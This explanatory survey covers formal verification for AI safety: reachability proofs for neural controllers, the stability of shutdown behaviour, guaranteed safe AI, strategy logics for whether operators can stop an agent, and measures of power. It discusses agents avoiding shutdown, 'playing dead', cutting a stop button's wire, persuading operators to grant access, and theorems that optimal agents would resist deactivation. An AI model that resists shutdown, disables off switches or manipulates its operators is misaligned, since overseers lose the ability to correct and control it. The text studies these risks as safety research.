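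Reachability analysis computes which states the closed loop of controller and environment can reach. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that these methods compute approximate sets because exhaustive checking is infeasible for systems with infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a neural network verifier can treat the controller and one step of the environment as a single computation. The verifier calculates a box that contains every possible next state, uses that box as the starting set for the next step, and so on. If no box touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for the number of steps checked.

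In the robot example, the upper end of the boxes falls from 0.5 to about 0.4, while the lower end drops by 0.2 at each step and reaches −10.5 after 50 steps. The boxes prove safety only for those 50 steps, whereas the barrier certificate proves it for all future steps.

Each box is usually somewhat too large, and the errors accumulate, as they do in unrolling. Splitting the boxes into smaller pieces reduces the errors, but the computation grows quickly. Dividing each of 12 state variables into ten parts gives $10^{12}$ pieces. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by working backwards through time as well as forwards from the starting states.

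The systems that current tools can handle are small. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition with 12 benchmarks and four tools. These are some of the results for one of the tools, CORA:

| System | State variables | Controller's hidden neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
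| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Unknown after 95 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| The same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |

Of the 23 problems, CORA proved 14, refuted seven and left two open, although one of the proofs covered a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specified. The spacecraft seemed stable in simulations, but the computed sets grew too large to confirm or refute this.

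Akinwande and colleagues tested their own tool, CLIPPER, on versions of similar benchmarks that advance in discrete time steps. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold. No tool proved the other two, for the quadrotor and the spacecraft. The researchers call scalability the central obstacle. Verifiers have handled far larger networks, such as VGGNet16, but only in isolation.

The VerticalCAS benchmark shows how much the result can depend on the environment model. VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot every second to climb or descend. The pilot can follow most advisories with any of several accelerations. Because some tools cannot cover every choice efficiently, the benchmark offers two simplified pilots, one who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

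CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart for both pilots when the plane starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, with the same networks, it proved this for the first pilot but found a violation for the second. The proofs don't cover a pilot who varies the acceleration in some other way.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A proof about a closed loop may not hold if the real environment differs from the model. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and treat avoiding shutdown as a central kind of power-seeking.

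Their first result concerns policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value from every state is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible value. Suppose that in the original environment, every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy reaches shutdown within $N$ expected steps from any state. Then in any sufficiently similar environment where no other state is too similar to shutdown, every $\varepsilon/2$-optimal policy reaches shutdown within $N+1$ expected steps.

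They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and by where actions lead:

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ c_R\,\big|R_1(s_1,a) - R_2(s_2,a)\big| + c_T\, W_d\big(P_1(s_1,a), P_2(s_2,a)\big) \Big\}$$

The subscripts refer to the two environments. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. The definition is recursive, so two states are close only if everything that can follow them is also close. Two environments are similar if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

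The proviso about states similar to shutdown is necessary because of what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. Suppose we add a Standby state to the door example. It works like Off, except that at each step it gives a reward of 0.001 and has a one in a thousand chance of returning the agent to the Hub. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $c_T = 0.9$, the distance between Standby and Off is at most 0.01, out of a maximum of 1. But an agent in Standby returns to the Hub after 1,000 steps on average, while an agent in Off never does.

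In their proof, every action that used to lead to shutdown leads to such a state instead. No near-optimal policy then reaches shutdown, although the environment has barely changed. They describe this as deceptive behaviour, but in this construction no policy could reach the real shutdown state. The agent does what it did before, but the off switch no longer works, so the example is better evidence of the need to check the switch than of deception by the agent.

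The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must be nearly optimal in the new environment for a known reward function, so the theorem doesn't help if the agent learned an unintended goal. Every near-optimal policy must also shut down from every starting state. The door example fails this condition if only Off counts as shutdown, because an agent that starts in Store can never leave.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that "sufficiently similar" may mean almost identical. They also point out that a policy with a low expected time to shutdown isn't necessarily safe. If every step has a one in 1,000 chance of ending the run, every policy stops within 1,000 steps on average, including policies that do harm in the meantime. An agent may also resist shutdown for a while before it stops.

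Their second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, and doesn't require a reward function. A state consists of the model's internal representation of its input (an embedding, which is a list of numbers) together with facts about the world that the model can't see. Each action is a word-piece. The result assumes finitely many states, and a policy whose output probabilities change at a limited rate as the embedding changes. If the environment changes by a small enough amount, the drop in the probability of eventually shutting down is less than the size of the change multiplied by

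$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states. If every other state has the same chance of leading to shutdown at each step, $\lambda$ is the probability of continuing.

With one shutdown state and $\lambda = 0.9$, the multiplier is 110. For an agent that writes about 1,000 word-pieces before it stops, $\lambda$ is 0.999 and the multiplier is about a million, so a change of one in a million is enough to make the guarantee meaningless. The size of the change also includes a factor for the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. The theorem shows that a tiny change cannot make the probability of shutdown suddenly drop, but it probably gives no useful numerical guarantee for current agents. Gunter and colleagues also doubt that their bounds are strong enough for practical use.

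They add that the problem gets harder as models become more capable. A model that is better at telling tests from real use will represent the two more differently, which increases the distance between the environments and weakens the bound. But developers can measure this distance, so they would at least have a warning.

### Many environments at once

We can require a property to hold in every environment in some class, rather than rely on one model being nearly right. When the environments differ in only a few features, we can include those features in the state. The door example does this by treating the door's position as part of the starting state. A disturbance or a pilot's choice works the same way, except that it can change at every step, so an invariant must hold for every permitted value at each step.

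A larger class of environments usually excludes more policies. Suppose Server 1 and Server 2 may have changed places, and the agent can't see whether they have. With the door open, five of the six policies never end in Server 1 in the original building, and five never do in the altered one. Only the four that stay out of the Corridor pass in both. The invariant consisting of the Hub, Off and Store proves that these four never end in Server 1 in either building. It would also work for buildings with any number of rooms behind the door, so a single check can cover infinitely many environments.

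This works because the buildings differ only in places that the agent never enters. If one building in the class had a server behind the door marked "Store" and another had one behind the door marked "Off", no policy would be safe in all of them. A class has to be large enough to include the real environment, but small enough that some useful policy is safe in every environment in it.

Putting probabilities on the environments lets us guarantee that an outcome is unlikely even when we can't rule it out. For example, a policy that goes through the Corridor and chooses Server 2 never ends in Server 1 if the servers are in their original places. If there is a 1% chance that someone has swapped them, it ends in Server 1 with probability 1%. If we know only that a swap is possible and can't put a probability on it, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the worst-case probability is 100%.

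### Modelling the world of an open-ended agent

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what can happen.

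Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this approach largely because testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the system will meet similar conditions in use, and they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

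Critics doubt that anyone can write a usable world model for an agent that talks to people, writes software and spends money. Engineers have well-understood equations for bridges, but there is nothing comparable for how a person will respond to an email. In the door example, the model assumes that the door stays as the operator set it. If the agent can message the operator and ask for the door to be opened, it has a route to the servers that the model leaves out, and a proof that it can't reach them gives little assurance. The model could instead let the operator do anything at any time, but then the operator could give any agent access, and no policy would be provably safe. The main disagreement is over whether there is a useful model between these two extremes.

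Defenders can reply that the model only needs to cover what matters to the specification, and that developers can restrict the channels through which a system acts. This is plausible for a system that only adjusts the output of power stations, but much less so for a general assistant, which is useful because it has many channels, including conversation. Ammann also wants programs to monitor whether incoming observations still fit the model. This would help with gradual changes, but a warning could come too late if the first observation that doesn't fit is the harm itself.

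The largest test of the idea so far is the Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by Dalrymple, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In early 2024 it aimed to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) reports that in November 2025 ARIA cancelled the phase that would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI for this workflow. Dalrymple said general AI models were improving so quickly that they would gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

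ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has also changed what it aims to verify. According to its web page, the applications strand originally targeted physical systems with quantitative guarantees and now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. One early candidate was a formally verified firewall. Ammann says international agreement to operate powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

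ARIA doesn't attribute these changes to any failure to build world models, so they are not direct evidence for the critics. But they move the programme towards the problems that are easiest to model, since a program's code largely determines what it does. The other uses Ammann mentions, such as balancing an energy grid and designing clinical trials, also involve far narrower environments than an open-ended agent would face. Her ambitious plans for a modelling language that can combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks are still goals in the 2026 thesis, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

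AI systems may make it much easier to write detailed models and find proofs about them. A small trusted program can check these proofs, however long, but it can't check whether the model leaves out part of the environment, such as the operator's inbox. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

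## Can logics of strategic ability state what an AI agent could enforce?

An operator who wants to be able to stop an agent needs a way to do so that works even if the agent resists. It is not enough that the agent stops in some possible future. Strategic ability is what an agent or group can bring about whatever the others do, and the standard language for describing it is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed ATL in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* for open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on choices their environment makes.

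ATL adds claims about the runs that a group can force by choosing its own moves. These claims fall between claims about all of a system's runs and claims about at least one run.

### Players, moves and strategies

A claim in ATL is true or false of a game structure. A game structure consists of players, a finite set of states, the facts that hold in each state, and the moves each player has there. A rule gives the next state for every combination of moves. Unlike a Markov decision process, a game structure can have several players, and the basic version has no probabilities or rewards.

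A player's strategy is a rule that picks a move on the basis of all the states so far. The formula

$$\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\,\varphi$$

is true in a state if the members of group $A$ have strategies that make $\varphi$ hold on every run that can follow, whatever the players outside $A$ do. If $A$ contains every player, this means that $\varphi$ holds on some run, because nobody is left to interfere. If $A$ is empty, it means that $\varphi$ holds on every run.

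Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with the memory system of Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. Engineers had specified in branching-time logic that it must always be possible for a given processor to eventually read and write a memory cell. A design can satisfy this even if the processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

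Ability also depends on what each player knows before choosing. In another of their examples, a process controls a switch $x$, which it can turn on but never off, and the environment sets a switch $y$ at every step. In the first version, the environment chooses $y$ without knowing what the process is about to do with $x$, while in the second it can make $y$ depend on that choice. Both versions allow the same sequences of states, but the environment can keep $x$ and $y$ equal forever only in the second.

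So no claim about a system's set of possible state sequences, including any hyperproperty, can express this ability. An operator who reviews each of an agent's actions before it takes effect differs in the same way from one who has to act at the same moment as the agent.

### The door example as a game

We turn the door example into a game by adding a start state in which the operator locks or opens the door. After that, only the agent moves. "Server" means Server 1 or Server 2.

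A model checker is a program that determines whether a logical claim holds in a model. To check whether group $A$ can eventually bring about some fact, it works backwards:

1. Start with the set $W$ of states where the fact holds.
2. Add every state from which $A$ can force the next state to be in $W$, whatever the others choose.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The claim is true in exactly the states that end up in $W$. This is called a fixed-point algorithm, because it stops when another round would leave the set unchanged. Here are the rounds for reaching a server:

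| Round | Agent alone | Agent and operator together |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Server 1, Server 2 | Server 1, Server 2 |
| 1 | Adds the Corridor | Adds the Corridor |
| 2 | Adds the Hub with the door open | Adds the Hub with the door open |
| 3 | Adds nothing | Adds the start state |

For the agent alone, the algorithm doesn't add the start state to the set, because the operator can lock the door and the agent can't reach a server from the locked Hub. The algorithm also produces a strategy. In each added state, the agent makes the move that led the algorithm to add that state, such as choosing Corridor at the open Hub.

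For "always" claims, the checker starts with every state where the fact holds and keeps removing those from which $A$ cannot force the next state to stay in the set. To check whether the operator can keep the agent out of the servers, it starts with the six states that are not servers. It removes the Corridor, and then the Hub with the door open, because the agent could go from there to the Corridor. The start state remains, since the operator can lock the door. If the operator does so, the four remaining states are an inductive invariant whatever the agent's policy.

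| Claim | Before the operator moves | Door locked | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach a server: $\langle\!\langle \text{agent} \rangle\!\rangle \Diamond\,\text{server}$ | False | False | True |
| The operator can keep the agent out: $\langle\!\langle \text{operator} \rangle\!\rangle \Box\,\neg\text{server}$ | True | True | False |
| Together they can reach a server: $\langle\!\langle \text{agent, operator} \rangle\!\rangle \Diamond\,\text{server}$ | True | False | True |

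### Ability and disposition

Once the door is open, "the agent can reach a server" is true whether the agent follows Policy 2 or Policy 1, which always goes to Store. The agent's ability to reach a server depends on its position, and the game structure lists its available moves but not its policy. No ATL formula about this structure can therefore determine whether the agent would use that ability.

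We can build a policy into the structure by deleting every move the agent wouldn't make under that policy. With Policy 1 built in, the agent can only go to Store, so "the agent can reach a server" becomes false. With Policy 2 built in, the operator gains the ability to make the agent end in Server 1 by opening the door. But "the agent can" then means no more than "the agent will", because the operator is the only player who still has a choice.

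"The agent cannot enforce reaching a server" means only that the others could stop the agent. It doesn't guarantee safety, because they may not do so. The claim is true before the operator moves, but Policy 2 ends in Server 1 if the operator opens the door. Alur and colleagues make a similar point about systems built from components. For a condition to hold on every run, it is necessary but not sufficient that no component can violate it alone. In the door example, neither the agent nor the operator can bring about entry to a server alone, but together they can.

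An agent is guaranteed not to reach a server if it and the operator can't reach one even by working together, as is the case once the door is locked. The guarantee also holds if the operator has a strategy that keeps the agent out and follows it.

Each guarantee covers every policy the agent could have, including ones nobody has examined, and doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. But ATL can't distinguish a trustworthy agent from a dangerous one in the same position. If we want an agent that can access the servers but won't misuse that access, ATL gives the same result for every candidate.

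### Strategy logic

An operator usually wants a standing ability to stop the agent, which lasts for as long as the agent runs. ATL can express this by putting one claim inside another:

$$\langle\!\langle\,\rangle\!\rangle\,\Box\,\langle\!\langle \text{operator} \rangle\!\rangle\,\Diamond\,\text{stopped}$$

In words, the operator can bring about a stop at every step of every run. Alur and colleagues' model of a railway crossing shows how a controller can lose such an ability. A train requests permission to enter the gate, and the controller can grant the request, deny it or delay it. The controller can keep the train out forever by denying every request. Once the controller has granted permission, only the train can choose whether to enter or give the permission up. The controller therefore has the ability to keep the train out at the start, but not at every step of every run.

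ATL is limited here because each $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle$ ranges over the players' strategies afresh, dropping any strategy chosen earlier in the formula. Suppose that at each step the operator can press a stop button, and at the same moment the agent either works or cuts the button's wire. Cutting the wire disables the button permanently, and a press in that same step also fails. In ATL, the agent then counts as unstoppable, because it could cut the wire immediately. But if the agent's strategy is never to cut the wire, the operator can stop it at any step, and we might want to express that.

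Strategy logic can express it because its formulas name strategies. In the version that Jha, Belardinelli and Toni (2019), in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory*, describe, $\exists x$ means "there is a strategy $x$" and $\forall x$ means "for every strategy $x$", with each variable belonging to one player. If $x$ belongs to the agent, and $y$ and $z$ belong to the operator, the claim is

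$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \Box\,\exists z\,\Diamond\,\text{stopped}$$

The agent has a strategy $x$ such that, whatever strategy $y$ the operator has followed so far, the operator can always switch to a strategy $z$ that stops the agent. The agent keeps following $x$ when the operator switches from $y$ to $z$. The formula is true in the example, because $x$ can be "never cut the wire".

ATL is the special case of strategy logic in which the members of $A$ must have strategies that achieve the result against all strategies of the others. Jha and colleagues use strategy logic to check debates, where a strategy determines how the proponent of an argument answers each attack on it. One winning condition they consider requires that the proponent's strategy wins and that there is no winning strategy for defending any argument the opponent uses against it. Which arguments the opponent uses depends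 on the proponent's strategy, so the condition has to keep referring to that strategy.

The stop-button formula requires only that the agent have a strategy that leaves it stoppable. The formula is equally true of an agent that cuts the wire at the first step, because that agent is in the same game. To find out whether a particular agent is stoppable, we would have to replace $x$ with that agent's own policy.

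Strategy logic can also compare strategies. For example, it can express that no player who missed its goal could have reached it by switching strategies while the others kept theirs. The players' strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, game theory's best-known definition of rational play. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents EVE, a tool for rational verification. The user writes each player's goal as a linear-time formula, and EVE checks whether a claim holds on some or all of the runs that a Nash equilibrium can produce.

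The door example shows how much the result depends on those goals:

| Agent's goal | Operator's goal | What happens in every Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a server | Keep the agent out of the servers | The operator locks the door |
| End in Store | Keep the agent out of the servers | The agent ends in Store, with the door open or locked |
| Reach a server | Open the door | The agent reaches a server |

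Rational verification therefore predicts what agents would do as well as what they could do, but it takes their goals as input. An agent that has only ever gone to Store with the door locked could have either of the goals in the table. The prediction also assumes that every player is rational in this sense, and Gutierrez and colleagues note that stricter definitions can rule out some of the runs that theirs allows.

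### What checking costs

The cost depends mainly on how much the language can express. ATL requires exactly one temporal operator after each $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle$. Its extension ATL\* allows combinations, such as "the group can make $p$ keep recurring forever". Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, list the known results for strategies that can use the whole history:

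| Logic | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|
| ATL | Complete for polynomial time |
| ATL\* | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| One-goal strategy logic, a fragment that includes ATL\* | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| Full strategy logic | Non-elementary |

Doubly exponential time can grow like $2^{2^n}$. A problem is non-elementary if no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time needed to solve it. Rational verification with linear-time goals is also complete for doubly exponential time.

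The time needed to check an ATL formula grows linearly with the length of the formula and with the number of transitions in the game. But Alur and colleagues point out that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the system's description. A system with 30 yes-or-no variables can have about a billion states.

These results also assume that every player sees the complete state. An agent with imperfect information can't tell some states apart, so it has to make the same move in them, and the fixed-point algorithm can then give the wrong answer. Suppose the door is open, but before the agent arrives, someone may have swapped the two server rooms without the agent being able to tell. In each version of the building, some move from the Corridor leads to Server 1, so the algorithm would add both versions of the Corridor, which implies that the agent can enforce reaching Server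 1. But the correct move is different in each version, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

When an agent can't tell some states apart, its ability can be defined objectively or subjectively. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers both definitions. On the objective definition, the agent's strategy needs to work only from the actual state. On the subjective definition, it must work from every state that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can open it in the objective sense, because some sequence of digits works and the burglar can enter it. The objective definition is the more cautious choice for safety, since an agent might correctly guess or learn which state it is in.

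If agents have imperfect information and can remember everything they have seen, ATL model checking is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can always give the correct answer. Alur and colleagues found a special case that an algorithm can settle in exponential time. If strategies depend only on what an agent currently sees, the problem is decidable but still hard. Checking whether a property holds in a Nash equilibrium is also undecidable with imperfect information and more than two players.

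### Probabilities, budgets and simple strategies

In probabilistic ATL, $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle^{\ge d}\varphi$ means that group $A$ can make $\varphi$ hold with probability at least $d$, whatever the others do. Strategies can be random, which sometimes helps. In the example where someone may have swapped the server rooms, an agent that always makes the same choice in the Corridor can't guarantee any chance of reaching Server 1. If it flips a fair coin, it gets there with probability 1/2 whether or not the rooms were swapped, so the formula for reaching Server 1 is true for $d = 0.5$.

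Kurpiewski and colleagues applied this logic to Perun, a suborbital rocket that can keep its engine running or switch it off. They estimated the probabilities of its movements from test flights and simulations and asked whether it could finish its mission close to the planned trajectory. Without probabilities, their tool, STV, took 0.12 seconds to confirm that the rocket could do so on a model with 11,210 states. With probabilities, the same check took 17 to 27 minutes on a model with 5,602 states and exceeded the four-hour limit on the one with 11,210.

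The answers also changed with the length of the model's time step. With one-second steps, the rocket could succeed with probability at least 0.5, but with steps of 0.5 or 0.2 seconds it could not. No model that finished within the time limit gave a probability as high as 0.9.

A strategy that worked in any weather would succeed with probability 1, so the result without probabilities seems to contradict the others. This is probably because the simpler model in effect let the rocket choose the weather. Modellers have to decide which player controls each uncertain event, and they overstate an agent's ability if they let the agent control chance events.

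Resource-bounded versions of ATL limit the resources a group may use to carry out its strategy. A model can also include the remaining budget in the state, as Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli did for an attack on a computer network. An attacker tries to take over five servers, and two defenders share a budget for monitoring and repairing them. The researchers searched for the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that, by the end of ten steps, the attacker no longer held a server it was trying to compromise. That budget ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on the rule that turned warning signs into a level of suspicion.

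Real defenders wouldn't see everything the attacker does. To represent this without making the problem undecidable, the researchers let the level of suspicion determine which actions the defenders could take. But the checker could still use the complete state, including the attacker's position, to choose among those actions, so the true minimum budget for defenders with limited information may be higher.

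Another restriction limits how complicated a strategy can be. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, and the agent follows the first one that applies. For example, Policy 2 can be written as "in the Corridor, go to Server 1; if the door is open, go to the Corridor; otherwise, go to Store". In natural ATL, $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle^{\le k}\varphi$ means that the group can enforce $\varphi$ with rules whose total length is at most $k$. Researchers introduced this logic to represent people, who can't follow arbitrarily complicated plans. If the agent is a language model that can follow a long strategy, a proof that no simple strategy reaches a server doesn't show that the agent can't reach one.

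### Tools and their limits

MCMAS is an established model checker for ATL. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their new tool, ATL\*AS, with a version of MCMAS for one-goal strategy logic. Both tools checked that each process sharing a resource can make sure it doesn't wait forever. With six processes, the model had only 257 states. ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS took almost 17 hours.

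The length of the formula can matter more than the size of the model. In one experiment, on a model with about 1,000 states, the formulas required a counter to reach one value, then the next, and so on. Running times grew roughly linearly up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. With 19 or more, the programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

| Tool | Model | Number of states | Time to check |
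|---|---|---|---|
| ATL\*AS | Counter, with runs that end | Over 3 million | Under 1.5 hours |
| ATL\*AS | Attacker and two defenders | Over 1 million | Under 1 hour |
| STV | Five AI modules, with one attacker | 93.6 million | About 7 hours |
| STV with probabilities | Rocket | 5,602 | 17 to 27 minutes |
| Qwen3-32B with a model checker | Natural strategies for 11 agents | 50 | About 200 seconds |

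The largest model in the table comes from *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023). Each module gathers data, trains an AI model and shares it with its neighbours, and an attacker can pass on a bad AI model while claiming that it is good. The modules have imperfect information, which made exact checking infeasible, but approximations gave a definite answer in every case with up to five agents. The attacker could ensure that at least one honest module's AI model stayed poor, but not that all of them did. The paper's discussion attaches these two conclusions to the wrong formulas. With six agents, the tool exceeded its eight-hour limit.

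*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to avoid searching every natural strategy. Qwen3-32B proposes a strategy from a description of the game, and a model checker accepts it only if it works. If it fails, the language model gets one more attempt, with an explanation of the failure. An earlier exhaustive-search tool took about five minutes on games with 12 states and timed out on games with 14, though it was much faster on the smallest games.

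The researchers counted 92% of 1,411 test cases as correct and excluded another 51 because the language model's output was cut off at its length limit. In 72 cases, the model found no strategy even though the group could win according to an ordinary ATL check, which doesn't limit the strategy's complexity. Some of these may not be mistakes, since the group may need a more complicated strategy than the limit $k$ allows.

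This method is better at showing that an agent can do something than that it can't. An accepted strategy proves the ability, but a failed search doesn't rule out another strategy that would have worked. Safety claims usually require showing that the agent can't do something. The ordinary ATL check can sometimes show this, because a group with no winning strategy of any kind has no simple one either.

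### Neural agents and language-model agents

None of the models in the table contains a trained network. The AI modules are hand-written state machines with variables for the amount of data and the quality of the model, and Qwen3-32B only searches for strategies. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk distinguish their study from work that verifies specific networks, and they accept that their abstract models leave out many details.

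The closest results for neural agents are closed-loop proofs, which show, for example, that a small network keeps a robot away from an obstacle whatever the disturbances. If we treat the disturbances as an opposing player, such a proof shows that this player can't force a collision while the network controls the robot. Because the network's policy is fixed, the result is about what the network would do and what its opponent could force.

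For a language-model agent, it may be more useful to leave the policy out of the proof. A proof that no strategy lets the agent reach a server holds for any network put in the agent's place, regardless of its size or how its developers retrain it. This avoids the main obstacle to verifying large networks, but modelling the environment remains just as hard.

ATL can also handle a possibility that is difficult for the closed-loop approach, that an agent might persuade its operator to open the door. We can put the operator in the agent's group, as if the agent could talk the operator into anything. Suppose opening the door takes two operators, who each have a key. The agent's group can then reach a server if it includes both operators, but not if it includes only one. So we can state exactly whose cooperation the agent would need, without modelling how a conversation might go.

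The same approach works for groups of agents. Adding members to a group never removes an ability, so a proof that 20 agents can't achieve something together also proves that none of the roughly one million smaller groups among them can.

The moves are harder to represent, because a game structure lists each player's moves in each state and a language model's move can be any text. A modeller could instead list only the commands that have effects, such as opening a file or sending a message. The modeller must then correctly describe what each command can do, including what happens when another program reads the message.

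The other main difficulty is that language-model agents see only their own context, can use everything in it, and usually see different things from one another. Model checking is undecidable in general for this combination of imperfect information and memory. Assuming that the agents see everything makes the problem decidable. This assumption errs on the safe side for agents we want to constrain, since extra information can only add to what they can enforce. Applying it to operators and monitoring systems is unsafe because it overstates what they can prevent.

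## Can power be measured and bounded?

An ATL formula can express that an agent is able to reach a server, but the formula is true whether the agent can reach one server or a thousand. Limiting how much power an agent gains therefore requires a numerical measure.

### Two measures of power

Power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, is a disposition. A person in handcuffs has little power because most goals are hard to achieve in handcuffs, including goals the person doesn't have.

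Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this disposition into a number, which they write as POWER. Draw a reward function $R$ at random, work out the best discounted total $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ that any policy could collect from state $s$, and average over the draws:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

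Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The agent's policy doesn't appear in the formula, so POWER in any given state is the same for Policy 1 and Policy 2.

If every place in the door example again has a random per-step reward between 0 and 1, and there is almost no discounting, only the place where the agent ends up matters. POWER is then the average reward of the best end place within reach, which is $n/(n+1)$ when the agent can reach $n$ end places.

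Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed an older measure, empowerment, in 2005. It comes from information theory and doesn't mention goals. Suppose an observer sees only the state an agent ends up in and tries to infer which actions the agent chose. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice could convey in this way:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)}\ I(a;\, s')$$

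Here $a$ is a sequence of a fixed number of actions, $s'$ is the state that follows it, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much $a$ and $s'$ reveal about each other. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose $a$. If the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly that many steps.

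| Place | End places within reach | POWER | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Corridor | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Hub, door locked | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Hub, door open | 4 | 4/5 | 2 bits |

With a discount factor of 0.9, only the last POWER value changes, to 0.79.

The two measures rank these places in the same order but grow at very different rates as rooms are added. With 100 rooms behind the door instead of two, POWER at the open Hub would rise from 0.80 to 0.99, while empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 6.7. POWER levels off because extra rooms hardly help an agent that already has a good one, but empowerment increases with every room the agent can reach.

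POWER can also differ between places that have the same empowerment. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent in a small room can stay in one spot or step to a second, but it can't remain in the second. With almost no discounting, its POWER is 7/12. If it could stay in both spots, its POWER would be 2/3. Two-step empowerment is 1 bit either way, because it depends on where the agent can be after two steps, not on whether it can stay there. Random errors, by contrast, can reduce empowerment proportionally more than POWER. If the agent's moves in the Corridor lead to the wrong server a quarter of the time, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.19.

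Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise empowerment because it has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals. POWER has such an interpretation, but it depends on which goals we average over. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER.

### The power-seeking theorems

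Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. With the door open, choosing the Corridor (2/3) seeks more power than choosing Off or Store (1/2 each). Their theorems give conditions under which optimal policies tend to make such choices.

The proof relies on swapping rewards, as Krakovna and Kramar's does. Swapping the rewards of Off and Server 1 turns every goal that favours Off into one that favours the Corridor, so at least as many goals favour the Corridor as favour Off.

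This works if the environment has a symmetry that lets us relabel states in pairs so that everything the agent could do after one action becomes something it could do after the other. The options behind the Corridor then contain a copy of the options behind Off. For any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, shuffling which state gets which reward then produces at least as many versions that favour the larger set of options as versions that favour the smaller one. This is what "most goals" means in the theorems.

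One version of the result holds at every discount rate but requires the copy to match step for step. It doesn't cover the choice at the Hub, because the route to Server 1 is one step longer than the route to Off. Another version covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It applies here because it compares only the places where the agent can end up. Of the 24 rankings of the four end places, the Corridor is the best move in 12, Store in six and Off in six. Shutdown is also a single end place, so avoiding it is the best choice under most goals, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

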